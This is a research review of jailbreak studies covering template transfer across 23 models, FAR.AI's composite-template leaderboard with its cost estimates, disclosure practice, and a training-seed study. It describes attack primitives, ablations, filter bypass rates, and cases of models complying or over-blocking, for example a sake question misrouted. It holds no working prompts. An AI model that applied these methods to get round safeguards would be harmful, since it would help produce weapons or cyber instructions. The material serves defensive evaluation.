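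They also wanted "single-use" requests, whose answers are useful only for causing harm. Many requests in older sets are dual-use. Someone can delete one incriminating word, get an answer to the ordinary programming question that remains, and use it for the original purpose. A jailbreak that rewords requests can therefore look more effective than it is. With ClearHarm, a full answer is much more likely to be a real failure of the model's safeguards.

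Hollinsworth and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet propose ClearHarm's categories and write its requests. They report that jailbreaks succeed less often on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT and two other sets. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports the opposite for PAIR, which succeeded substantially more often on ClearHarm than on HarmBench, whichever model wrote the prompts. Both results could be right, because Hollinsworth and colleagues don't name HarmBench among their comparison sets. The PAIR test also used only the first 50 requests, which may not represent the whole set. Still, a high ASR on ClearHarm doesn't imply an even higher one on other requests.

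The LessWrong study tested 23 models from seven developers, with two reasoning settings where possible. In one, reasoning was off or as low as the developer allowed ("minimal" below), and in the other it was high. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies using StrongREJECT's instructions, and only a perfect score counted as a success. The reply that scored 0.875 in the earlier StrongREJECT example would count as a failure here. The reported success rates are therefore lower than they would be with a looser threshold.

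### How far the template transferred

| Model | ASR, minimal reasoning | ASR, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 | not tested | 99.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 98.9% |
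| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.8% | 53.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17.3% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 11.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

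The nine most vulnerable models, from five developers, fully answered between 84% and 100% of the requests. The text around the slot was the same for all of them, so this is strong evidence of model transfer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had written the requests for ClearHarm, answered all 179, but the three newer Anthropic models answered none. The test included no OpenAI models.

The bare requests matter most for models in the middle of the table. Gemini, Grok and Kimi models all answered a noticeable share of requests without the template, so the template doesn't explain every success on those models. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 bare requests, almost always noting that the information was public, and none with the template.

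A coding agent checked the judge by looking for replies marked as successes that opened with a refusal. By the author's counts, 30 of the 3,068 successes did, most of them from Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The 17 shortest, including the only success on Muse Spark 1.1, may be false positives. All five successes on Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning opened with a refusal, though two continued at length after it.

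These errors are too few to change the high rates. But the check is close to keyword matching and can't show whether an answer is correct. A long, confidently worded set of instructions could get a perfect score and still not work. This is a concern because jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse.

### Categories of harm

The template worked on weapons requests of every type as well as on cyber requests, so it also transferred between payloads. Averaged over all models and settings, its ASR was 47% for cyber requests and 37% for the rest. (Those two figures imply about 39% overall, while the counts for individual models give 41%, a small mismatch of unclear origin.)

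Gemini 3.1 Pro alone accounts for more than a quarter of the ten-point gap between categories, so the gap is less general than it looks from the averages. With minimal reasoning, the model answered 26 of the 29 cyber requests and 35 of the other 150. With high reasoning, it answered 19 of the cyber requests and 26 of the others. Models that answered nearly everything or nearly nothing couldn't add much to the gap.

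The author sees a weakness in safety training and safeguards for cyber requests, which would fit the competing-objectives explanation. Alternatively, models may answer cyber requests more readily even without the template, in which case the template adds no more for these requests than for other categories. Comparing each category's results with results for the same requests without the template would help settle this.

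The author also tried a variant in which the user asks an ordinary question and the model gives harmful advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro continued to do this over several turns of a conversation, and in one test it gave dangerous encouragement to a simulated user in distress. This shows that the template can be adapted to another task, but the author demonstrated it on only one model and gave no success rate.

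### Reasoning helped some models and not others

Developers often hope that a model that reasons before answering will notice harmful requests. Of the 19 models that the author tested at both settings, eleven had a lower ASR with high reasoning, four a higher one and four the same. Some of these changes are tiny, but the fall on Kimi K2.5 from 99.4% to 23.5% is far too large to be chance.

The rise on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 91.6% to 98.9%, is smaller but probably also real. It is 13 more answers out of 179, or about three standard errors if the requests are independent. The author read summaries of the reasoning and found that both Gemini 2.5 models seemed to accept the template's premise at once, then used the extra reasoning to plan a more detailed answer. Kimi K3 went from 20.1% to 0%, and at least 86% of its reasoning texts explicitly described the prompt as a jailbreak attempt. When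 Kimi K2.5 complied, it wrote about two and a half times as much reasoning as when it refused, including some arguments that the information was already public.

ASR can fall with reasoning for reasons other than better judgement. The template succeeded 16 fewer times on Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning. But ten of the model's replies with high reasoning began to comply and then collapsed into repeated words or unrelated text, compared with two with minimal reasoning, so up to half of the drop could be a malfunction. The whole drop is also within about two standard errors, so it may be chance.

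Filters may explain other changes. Muse Spark 1.1 returned an empty reply to 114 requests with minimal reasoning and to all 179 with high reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave mostly very short replies with high reasoning. The author suspects that Meta and Google run a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and stops the reply. If so, reasoning helps by giving the monitor something to inspect, even when the model itself would have answered.

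Other researchers have switched reasoning on and off in the same open models, and they disagree too:

- *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports more unsafe answers with reasoning on all four sizes of Qwen3 tested. The rate rose from 47.1% to 52.8% on the smallest and from 18.3% to 20.0% on the largest, which has 8 billion parameters. The last of these increases was not quite statistically significant.
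- *SafeRBench* (2025) also used Qwen3 and found that reasoning made the smallest model and the 235-billion-parameter model riskier, but made mid-sized ones safer.
- Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, sampled 32 replies per prompt with and without reasoning on four open models. Three became more compliant with reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more, including more harmless requests.

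Ri and colleagues argue that models mostly don't use their reasoning to decide whether to refuse. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a model would refuse, using the model's internal state at the first word of its reasoning. Given one prompt that led to a refusal and one that led to an answer, the classifier picked out the refused one 84% to 95% of the time. For 70% to 97% of prompts, the usual outcome, refusal or answer, was the same with and without reasoning.

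Kimi K2.5 doesn't fit that pattern. Its successes fell from 178 to 42, so at least 136 of the requests that had succeeded (76%) now failed. The LessWrong author collected only one reply per request in each setting, but random variation can't plausibly explain a change that large. Perhaps reasoning matters more when a template hides a model's usual cues for refusing and the model has to work out what the prompt is for. Or Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, may have trained K2.5 to check for jailbreaks while reasoning. Together with the split between Gemini 2.5 and later Gemini models, the results suggest that how a developer trains a model's reasoning matters more than whether the model reasons.

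### Which parts of the template mattered

The author divided the template into six components and tested it with one component removed at a time. These tests set the models to minimal reasoning and left out the newest ones. The author withheld what each component contained.

The components' importance differed between models. Removing the most important one cut the ASR from 100% to 2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only to 47% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five of the six components mattered on at least one model. The sixth had no effect on any model, which surprised the author, who had expected it to help prevent refusals.

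Removing components one at a time can miss redundancy. If two components do the same job, removing either changes little, although removing both might disable the template. The sixth component may therefore duplicate another rather than be useless. The author also argues that models remain vulnerable to combinations of techniques even where developers have trained against each one. That is plausible, and the large drops show that some components depend on the others. Testing it properly would require trying each technique alone on the same models.

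The ablations also show how much a result can depend on the exact version of a template. Someone who had tested a version without the most important component would have reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost immune. Maple and colleagues propose a measure of this problem, the share of the best version's ASR that disappears when one averages over all versions:

(best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

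They tried 36 versions of an attack that teaches the model a code. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the best version reached 81% and the average was 15.9%, so the measure is (81 − 15.9) / 81, or about 0.80. Every request succeeded with at least one version. The LessWrong study's main results come from a single version that the author refined over several days, so they probably overstate how well a typical version would do. They also understate what someone with several versions could achieve, and the 0% results are the most likely to change.

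### Old models against new ones

The template's success rate fell from 100% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0% on its successors, which looks like clear progress. The author attributes the drop to both better safety training and safeguard classifiers. Comparing the old and new models can't show how much each contributed, because Anthropic changed both, and only Anthropic could run the new models with their classifiers off.

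Based on the empty replies, Anthropic's filters seemed to block about half of the requests to Opus and Sonnet but none of those to Haiku 4.5, which also had an ASR of 0%. If Haiku had no filter, training alone was enough to stop this template. But the author warns that a filter could also return a short refusal that looks as if it came from the model.

The same data weaken the author's claim that the contrast between Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 99.4% and Muse Spark 1.1 at 0.6% clearly demonstrates that layered safeguards work. With minimal reasoning, 65 requests to Muse Spark got past the filter that returns empty replies, and at most one of them succeeded. The model itself probably refused most of the others, so a large part of the improvement may have come from training. Grok's filter helped even less, blocking 30% to 41% of the bare requests but none of those in the template. The newer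 Grok models refused most of the templated requests anyway.

Timing also complicates the comparison. The author developed the template in September 2025 on models available then and never tuned it for the ones released later. Attacks written for the newer models might do much better, as they did on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. Some developers may also have seen the template, which the author began reporting that same month. Grok 4, one of the easiest models to jailbreak that autumn, had an ASR of only 11.2% in the later test. xAI may have fixed that particular weakness, though it has not confirmed this.

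The author also ran each test only once. None of the newer Anthropic models answered in any of its 358 attempts across the two settings. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.8% could produce that result about one time in twenty, and an attacker could succeed at that rate by trying repeatedly. The template clearly doesn't work well on these models, but one run isn't enough to show that they are completely resistant, as the author describes them.

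### Withholding the template

The author published the results and a general account of the techniques, but not the template itself, and offered a private report to developers and government AI safety institutes. The author reasoned that each technique was already public, but that the full text would let anyone use the jailbreak without skill. The author also worried that naming the most vulnerable models might direct attackers to them.

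MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks, also keeps the attack texts in its jailbreak benchmark private. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, leaves out the exact prompts too, but its author told no developer before publishing because the techniques were already known. The LessWrong author also used known techniques but tried to tell developers. Telling them seems better when the template is reusable, because a developer can train against a specific text or block it even when the techniques behind it are old.

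Because the template is unpublished, nobody outside the group that received the private report can rerun the test, check the ablations or try the template on newer models. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) recommends telling affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and releasing working code where appropriate, because attackers will find time to rebuild an attack while defenders often won't. It also asks researchers who withhold code to explain why. The LessWrong author waited about a year and explained the decision. Withholding the text seems right for a template that produces detailed weapons instructions on many models, but readers then have to take the results largely on trust.

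### Telling several developers at once

When a template works on models from several companies, reporting it to only one leaves the others exposed. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers who find flaws report them to nobody, or to only one of the affected developers.

Rich Barton-Cooper, who carried out the 23-model study, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite route for reporting jailbreaks (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026). To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher had to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Neither company's terms make clear whether a researcher may warn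 another developer about the same template.

Google, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google pointed users to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a method. xAI gave an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of harmful replies, and received only an automated response.

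Part of the disagreement is about what kind of flaw a jailbreak is. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a system for reporting individual flaws is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats most weaknesses in safeguards as behavioural flaws but classes universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, which Transluce reports to developers in advance. The policy counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if a specific, feasible fix exists. A single fixed template probably meets that condition, but models' general susceptibility to combinations of old techniques may not.

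Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same terms for other kinds of harm. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify every affected developer at once and set a deadline before publication. Longpre and Appel had called for a similar centre in 2025. The precedent is CERT/CC, which has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

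Both writers have a stake in the proposal, since finding and reporting jailbreaks is part of their work. But the gap they describe matters for a template like this one, which worked on models from several companies. A clearinghouse would also need a common way to grade severity, because developers have so far used their own, often private, rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the draft as unfinished and open for comment until 21 December.

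## Composite templates tested on four leading models

The 23-model study tested a single template that few people have read. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that made ClearHarm, built 1,500 templates, mostly from techniques anyone can find online, and tested them on each of four leading commercial models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report hundreds of universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They call a jailbreak universal if its ASR is above 75% in at least one of five domains of harm.

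### Building templates from parts

The researchers call a single technique a primitive. A composite combines two or more primitives in a particular arrangement. A variant is a composite with every detail fixed, such as whether a document is in JSON or XML. FAR.AI ran and scored the variants. Each variant works as a template because it can hold any payload.

The pool has 67 primitives of four types, shown here with invented examples for the question "How long should I boil an egg?"

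| Type | Number | What it does | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Holds the payload | A kitchen notice with a gap for the question |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds other text or context | A line saying that the reader is a new cook |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the text | The question in capital letters |
| Follow-up | 6 | Adds a fixed message after the first reply | "Please add more detail." |

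The primitives include role-play, document formats, appeals to authority and encodings. Even with at most one transformation per variant, they allow more than 100 million valid combinations. A program assembled 1,000 variants from randomly chosen parts. One experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, assembled the other 500 from parts that tend to work in practice. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly, so the expert couldn't rely on a single favourite strategy.

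Timm and colleagues took most of the ideas from papers, code repositories and forums, but they usually rewrote published prompts instead of copying them. They expected that developers had blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts, but that the same mechanisms would still work in new words. They did not test this assumption by running the original prompts for comparison, though it fits the earlier evidence that small edits can revive old role-play templates. Exact copies can evidently still work where a developer hasn't blocked them, since FAR.AI's *News* page describes a May 2026 test in which a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

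### The requests

The test used 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half come from the DeepHarm set and ask for technical information that is harmful whatever the user's purpose. The other half, from the Propensity set, openly state a harmful purpose. To count as universal, a jailbreak has to succeed on about 54 of the 72 requests in a domain, so it can't qualify by succeeding on only one of the two sets.

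A jailbroken DeepSeek model drafted the DeepHarm requests, and two outside experts reviewed each one. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where some requests might have a legitimate use. But when the researchers asked the four target models to classify the requests as harmful or safe, the models labelled them harmful or blocked them in all but one of 1,440 cases.

Timm and colleagues also sent every request ten times without a template and counted a request as answered if any reply complied. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Repeated tries therefore explain almost none of the templates' success on Grok and Gemini. The studies of document formats could not show this for their own results.

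### The judge and its errors

GPT-5.4 mini scored each reply from 0 to 1 on three scales. To pass, a reply had to score at least 0.75 for compliance and 0.75 for relevance to the original request. It also had to include at least half of a list of harmful details that a full answer might contain. For the egg question, the list might include the time, the heat, the amount of water and how to cool the egg, so a reply with only the time and the heat would just pass this check. The list is useful because newer models often give a safe partial answer that sounds cooperative.

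Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand, and the judge initially agreed with them on 86%. Reviewers then re-examined only the 84 disagreements, which could only raise agreement, and it rose to 89.0%. After this review, the judge had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. The sample included replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro and from older versions of Grok, Claude and GPT.

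These errors make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If the judge catches 76.4% of successes and wrongly counts 2.3% of failures as successes, a variant would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The 98% figure is probably too high because, for Grok and Gemini, the researchers chose about equal numbers of replies that the judge had labeled successes and failures, which distorts the miss rate for a variant that usually works. Still, the counts of universal jailbreaks are more likely to be too low than too high.

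The judge's miss rate was highest in biology, where it missed a third of real successes (20 of 60), compared with 11.4% in cyber. Finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is therefore weaker evidence of security than finding none in cyber. If the judge missed a third of successes for every variant, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score 67% and never count as universal. The miss rate must vary between variants, though, because the expert's variants passed the threshold in biology ten times on the older Grok 4.3.

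### Three stages of testing

Running 1,500 variants on 360 requests and four models would take 2.16 million prompts, before any follow-ups. To save money, Timm and colleagues tested in stages and decided separately for each combination of variant, model and domain:

1. They tried every variant on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests from the same domain and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
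3. They ran what was left on all 72 requests and applied the 75% threshold.

The early stages probably discarded few good variants. A variant that scores 75% on average would fail the first stage by chance about 3% of the time, and the second almost never. The last stage is a fair test of payload transfer because 40 of its 72 requests were not used to select the surviving variants.

The models ran through their developers' commercial services, so any filters were active. Grok and Gemini ran at their highest reasoning settings. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium reasoning in the first stage, which probably made them a little easier to jailbreak, so the settings don't explain why they resisted better.

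### Random search and expert guidance

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's pool was half the size of the random pool, so the raw counts understate how much expertise helped. An expert variant was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok, and 26 times as likely on Gemini.

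FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds up the columns and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks on Grok and 249 on Gemini. The variants differ, but many share most of their parts, so a developer might stop many of them with a single fix.

Grok 4.5 had looked secure in the 23-model study, but a model can resist one strong template almost completely and still be vulnerable to hundreds of others.

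The researchers could also use the random variants to estimate each technique's average effect, by comparing the ASR of variants with and without it. This works because a program chose the augmentations, transformations and follow-ups independently of each other. The five techniques that the expert favoured most, relative to random search, all had positive effects. Five that the expert left out had little effect or a negative one. So the expert's advantage came at least partly from leaving out techniques that didn't help.

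Timm and colleagues argue that expertise makes attacks on the same weak points more effective but does not uncover new kinds of weak point. Their evidence is that the two pools' average ASRs have a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of two models and five domains. This shows that both pools did best in the same domains, but not that they succeeded for the same reasons, since two quite different attacks could both fail in biology because of the same filter.

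FAR.AI's Adam Gleave suggests in a Cognitive Revolution interview, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that people are still better than a search program at recognising patterns that generalise. The test can't show this, because its program never learned from its results. In a fairer comparison, the program would use the effects measured in the first 1,000 variants to choose the parts for the next 500. The human results also depend on one expert's skill.

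### Transfer between domains

Most universal jailbreaks from random search worked in only one domain, while the expert's set had many more that worked in at least three. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a few worked in four. The expert had not tuned the variants for any model or domain, so a determined attacker could probably find more of both kinds.

In biology, none of the random variants was universal on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of the expert's variants was universal on Grok 4.5. The judge's misses may explain some of this, but the developers also seem to protect biology more heavily. When Timm and colleagues sent the bare requests, they recorded how many each service blocked before the model wrote anything. Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests and almost none in the other four domains. Grok's blocked about 82% in biology, 39% in chemistry and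 fewer than 10% elsewhere.

Blocking at that point can't fully explain the results for the two secure models. Anthropic's service blocked every bare request to Fable 5, in all five domains, so those requests never tested the model itself. But OpenAI's service blocked less than 3% of the chemistry requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, and still no variant was universal in chemistry. Refusal training or a later filter must have stopped the rest.

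The leaderboard also doesn't penalise a model for refusing harmless questions. A service that blocked every question about chemistry would get a perfect score in that domain. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated it as a biology question and routed it to an older model.

Without a template, none of the four models answered any of the Propensity requests, which state a harmful purpose, even in ten tries. With a working template, those requests were barely harder to get answered than the technical ones in DeepHarm. Gleave suggests that developers may not bother to train against stated intent because an attacker can leave it out, or that they may have missed an easy improvement.

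### What it costs to find one

FAR.AI calculated its headline costs by dividing its spending on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gives an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks found gives a total search cost of roughly $3,650 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. These figures cover only payments to use the models and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

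The technical report doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that $58 is enough for an attack that works on Grok in every domain tested. In the report, a jailbreak counts if it succeeds in just one domain, and none was universal in biology.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, not hundreds, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. Their imagined attacker tries variants in random order, screens each on eight requests, and runs a longer test only on those that pass. The longer test uses 103 requests, enough to distinguish a true success rate of 75% from one of 85% with reasonable confidence. The estimate is

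cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (n / W) × R

where c is the average price of one attempt, s is the average chance that a variant passes the screen, n is the number of variants, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. If a tenth of variants pass the screen, the attacker spends 17.5 requests on each variant on average instead of 103.

R corrects for near-duplicates. For each pair of variants, the researchers ignore any techniques that all variants share, then divide the number of techniques the pair has in common by the number that appear in either. Two variants made from A, B, C and from A, B, D share two of four techniques, so their overlap is 0.5. For m equally successful variants that all overlap by the same amount ρ, the effective number of separate jailbreaks is

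m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Ten variants with an overlap of 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, separate jailbreaks. R is then 5.5, and the estimated cost is 5.5 times as high.

This correction is a sensible way to count separate weaknesses, but it seems out of place in an estimate of an attacker's costs. If 63 of 1,000 variants work and the attacker tries them in random order, the first success comes after about 16 tries on average, however similar the 63 are. The correction therefore probably makes the cost estimates too high.

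| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | none found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | none found | $393 | $316 | $581 |

An attacker who skips the screen and runs the full test on every variant would pay $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini, in the domains where a universal jailbreak was found. Timm and colleagues also varied the other assumptions, and Grok stayed cheaper than Gemini in every case. The cost ranking of the domains is less stable, since cyber is Grok's cheapest domain in the launch post's plain averages, at $24, but the most expensive of the four priced domains in the table.

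### What zero successes can show

No variant was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That doesn't mean that no combination of these techniques would be. Suppose that a share p of all valid combinations is universal on a model. The chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none is (1 − p)^1000. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

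p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

So up to about 0.3% of combinations could be universal, based on the common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of trials. With more than 100 million valid combinations, there could be 300,000 or more universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make such a number less likely, but the same calculation doesn't apply to them because they are not a random sample.

FAR.AI used this limit to estimate the cost of jailbreaking the models that resisted. If at most 0.3% of variants work, an attacker should expect to try at least 333 before finding one that does, which the report estimates would cost more than $14,200. The press release describes this as more than a hundred times the $58 cost for Grok.

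The $14,200 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. The same figure appears for all twelve combinations of model and domain without a success, although the models have different prices. It also hardly changes whether the attacker screens variants on one request, on thirty or not at all, although the formula implies that it should. The discrepancy is clearest for Grok in biology. FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on its random search of Grok across all five domains. Trying 333 variants is a third of that search, so it should cost at most about $1,200, even if all the money was spent on biology. Timm and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the bound may assume a more expensive attacker or another model's prices.

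The $58 and $14,200 figures also come from different methods. The ranking still holds, since 63 and 18 successes against none is a real difference, but the "more than a hundredfold" estimate is much less certain.

### Attacks that adapt to the target

FAR.AI tested only variants fixed in advance, including their follow-up messages. It left out what it calls dynamic attacks, which keep revising a prompt against the target, as PAIR and NeuronFuzz do. Timm and colleagues write that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop improving, but that running adaptive attacks for so many variants and requests would cost too much.

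This matters most for the two models with no successes. In an earlier FAR.AI test of layered filters, listed on its *News* page, conventional attacks never succeeded, but an attack that got past the filters layer by layer succeeded 71% of the time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says his team worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its classifiers, and in both cases found several attacks and helped to fix them. Those systems are older, but Gleave estimates that a determined expert can still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

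Persistence may also matter. Gray Swan, the company behind the agent competitions, later launched a tracker that covers newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. FAR.AI's variants applied very little pressure, using one prompt and at most a scripted follow-up.

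The test also didn't check whether the answers were correct. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks make answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work from Anthropic in which this loss disappears as models become more capable. The human labels required specific, consistent detail, but the labellers were not experts in weapons or malware. The large gap between the models would probably remain if accuracy were checked, but it is unknown how much any one of the 448 jailbreaks on Grok would really help an attacker.

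### Developers' responses and newer models

FAR.AI sent its full findings to all four companies before publication. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind responded that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. Anthropic credited its investment in safeguards, while OpenAI and xAI did not comment publicly. Shah is partly right, since the leaderboard counts every universal jailbreak equally. But each universal jailbreak of Gemini produced detailed answers to most of the requests in a domain of serious harm, so few of them can be trivial.

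FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, but its *News* page lists no new edition since July, so the results describe models as they were in June and July 2026. The previous versions from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. The ten biology jailbreaks that worked on xAI's Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other domain.

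Rankings from F5 Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, suggest that Grok's position may have changed since. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) put Fable 5 at the top of F5's August ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, in line with FAR.AI's results. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* page has since placed the newer Grok 4.7 third. F5 uses its own attacks and scoring, so this isn't evidence that Grok 4.7 would resist FAR.AI's variants, but it is a reason not to assume that Grok 4.7 shares Grok 4.5's weaknesses.

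## 150 small models and 91 templates: what decides whether a template transfers

When a template works on one commercial model and fails on another, the cause could be the training text, the safety training, a filter or chance. Outsiders can't tell which, because developers keep their training details private. Chang and colleagues could separate these causes because they gave 75 openly released models the same safety training twice and compared which jailbreak prompts worked on each of the resulting 150 models. Two models trained on the same text and the same safety examples were still vulnerable to noticeably different prompts.

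### Three ways for two models to differ

The 75 starting models come from DataDecide, a public collection made for comparing training data. Each has 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, which makes them tiny by commercial standards. They differ in two ways, and the safety training adds another:

- **Data recipe.** This is the text a model first learns from, including how its makers chose, filtered and mixed the sources. There are 25 recipes.
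- **Pretraining seed.** A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. This one sets the model's starting values and the order in which it reads the text. Each recipe has three runs with different seeds, which read the same text in different orders.
- **Post-training seed.** This sets the order of the examples in post-training, which includes the safety training. Chang and colleagues used two for each starting model.

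Each model received 3,212 jailbreak prompts and generated 20 replies to each. A prompt's non-refusal rate is the share of coherent replies that a judge model did not label as refusals. If all 20 replies are coherent and the judge labels 5 as refusals, the rate is 0.75.

For each pair of models, the researchers then calculated the correlation between their rates across all the prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rates rise and fall together perfectly, even if one model refuses more often overall. Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would fall short of 1. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the raw correlation r by how consistently each model agrees with itself:

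corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities, each calculated by comparing one half of that model's replies with the other half. With a raw correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of 0.945, the corrected correlation is 0.984.

### A new run matters more than new data

| What differs between the two models | Correlation of non-refusal rates | Chance that a prompt reliable on one is reliable on the other | Rank correlation of the 91 templates |
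|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 | 75.0% | 0.980 |
| Pretraining run, same data recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% | 0.741 |
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.779 | 58.7% | 0.713 |

("Reliable" means that the model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten.)

Two models safety-trained from the same pretraining run were jailbroken by almost the same prompts. Using a different pretraining seed lowered the correlation between the two models' failures by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. For all 25 recipes, the correlation was highest when the models shared a pretraining run, lower when the seed differed, and lowest when the recipe differed too.

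Changing the seed seems to matter mainly because it produces a separate run. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, on their own computers. The chips can add numbers in slightly different orders, which changes the rounding, and in a short test such runs differed after the first training step. After the same safety training, the average correlation among the original and the two reruns was 0.844, much closer to 0.811 than to 0.984. So knowing a model's training text and seed would not be enough to fully predict which jailbreaks would work on it.

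These correlations describe *which* prompts break a model, and different factors may determine *how often* it breaks. The data recipe accounted for an estimated 49% of the variation in average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. But the uncertainty range for the 49% is 12% to 70%, and with another judge the pretraining run accounted for more than the recipe.

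### Template strength, request difficulty and fit

Any two models will agree to some extent, because some templates are strong on all models and some requests are easy on all models. To remove this source of agreement, Chang and colleagues used the 1,212 HarmBench prompts that combine 91 templates with 300 requests. They had already dropped 18 templates that overlapped with the safety training data.

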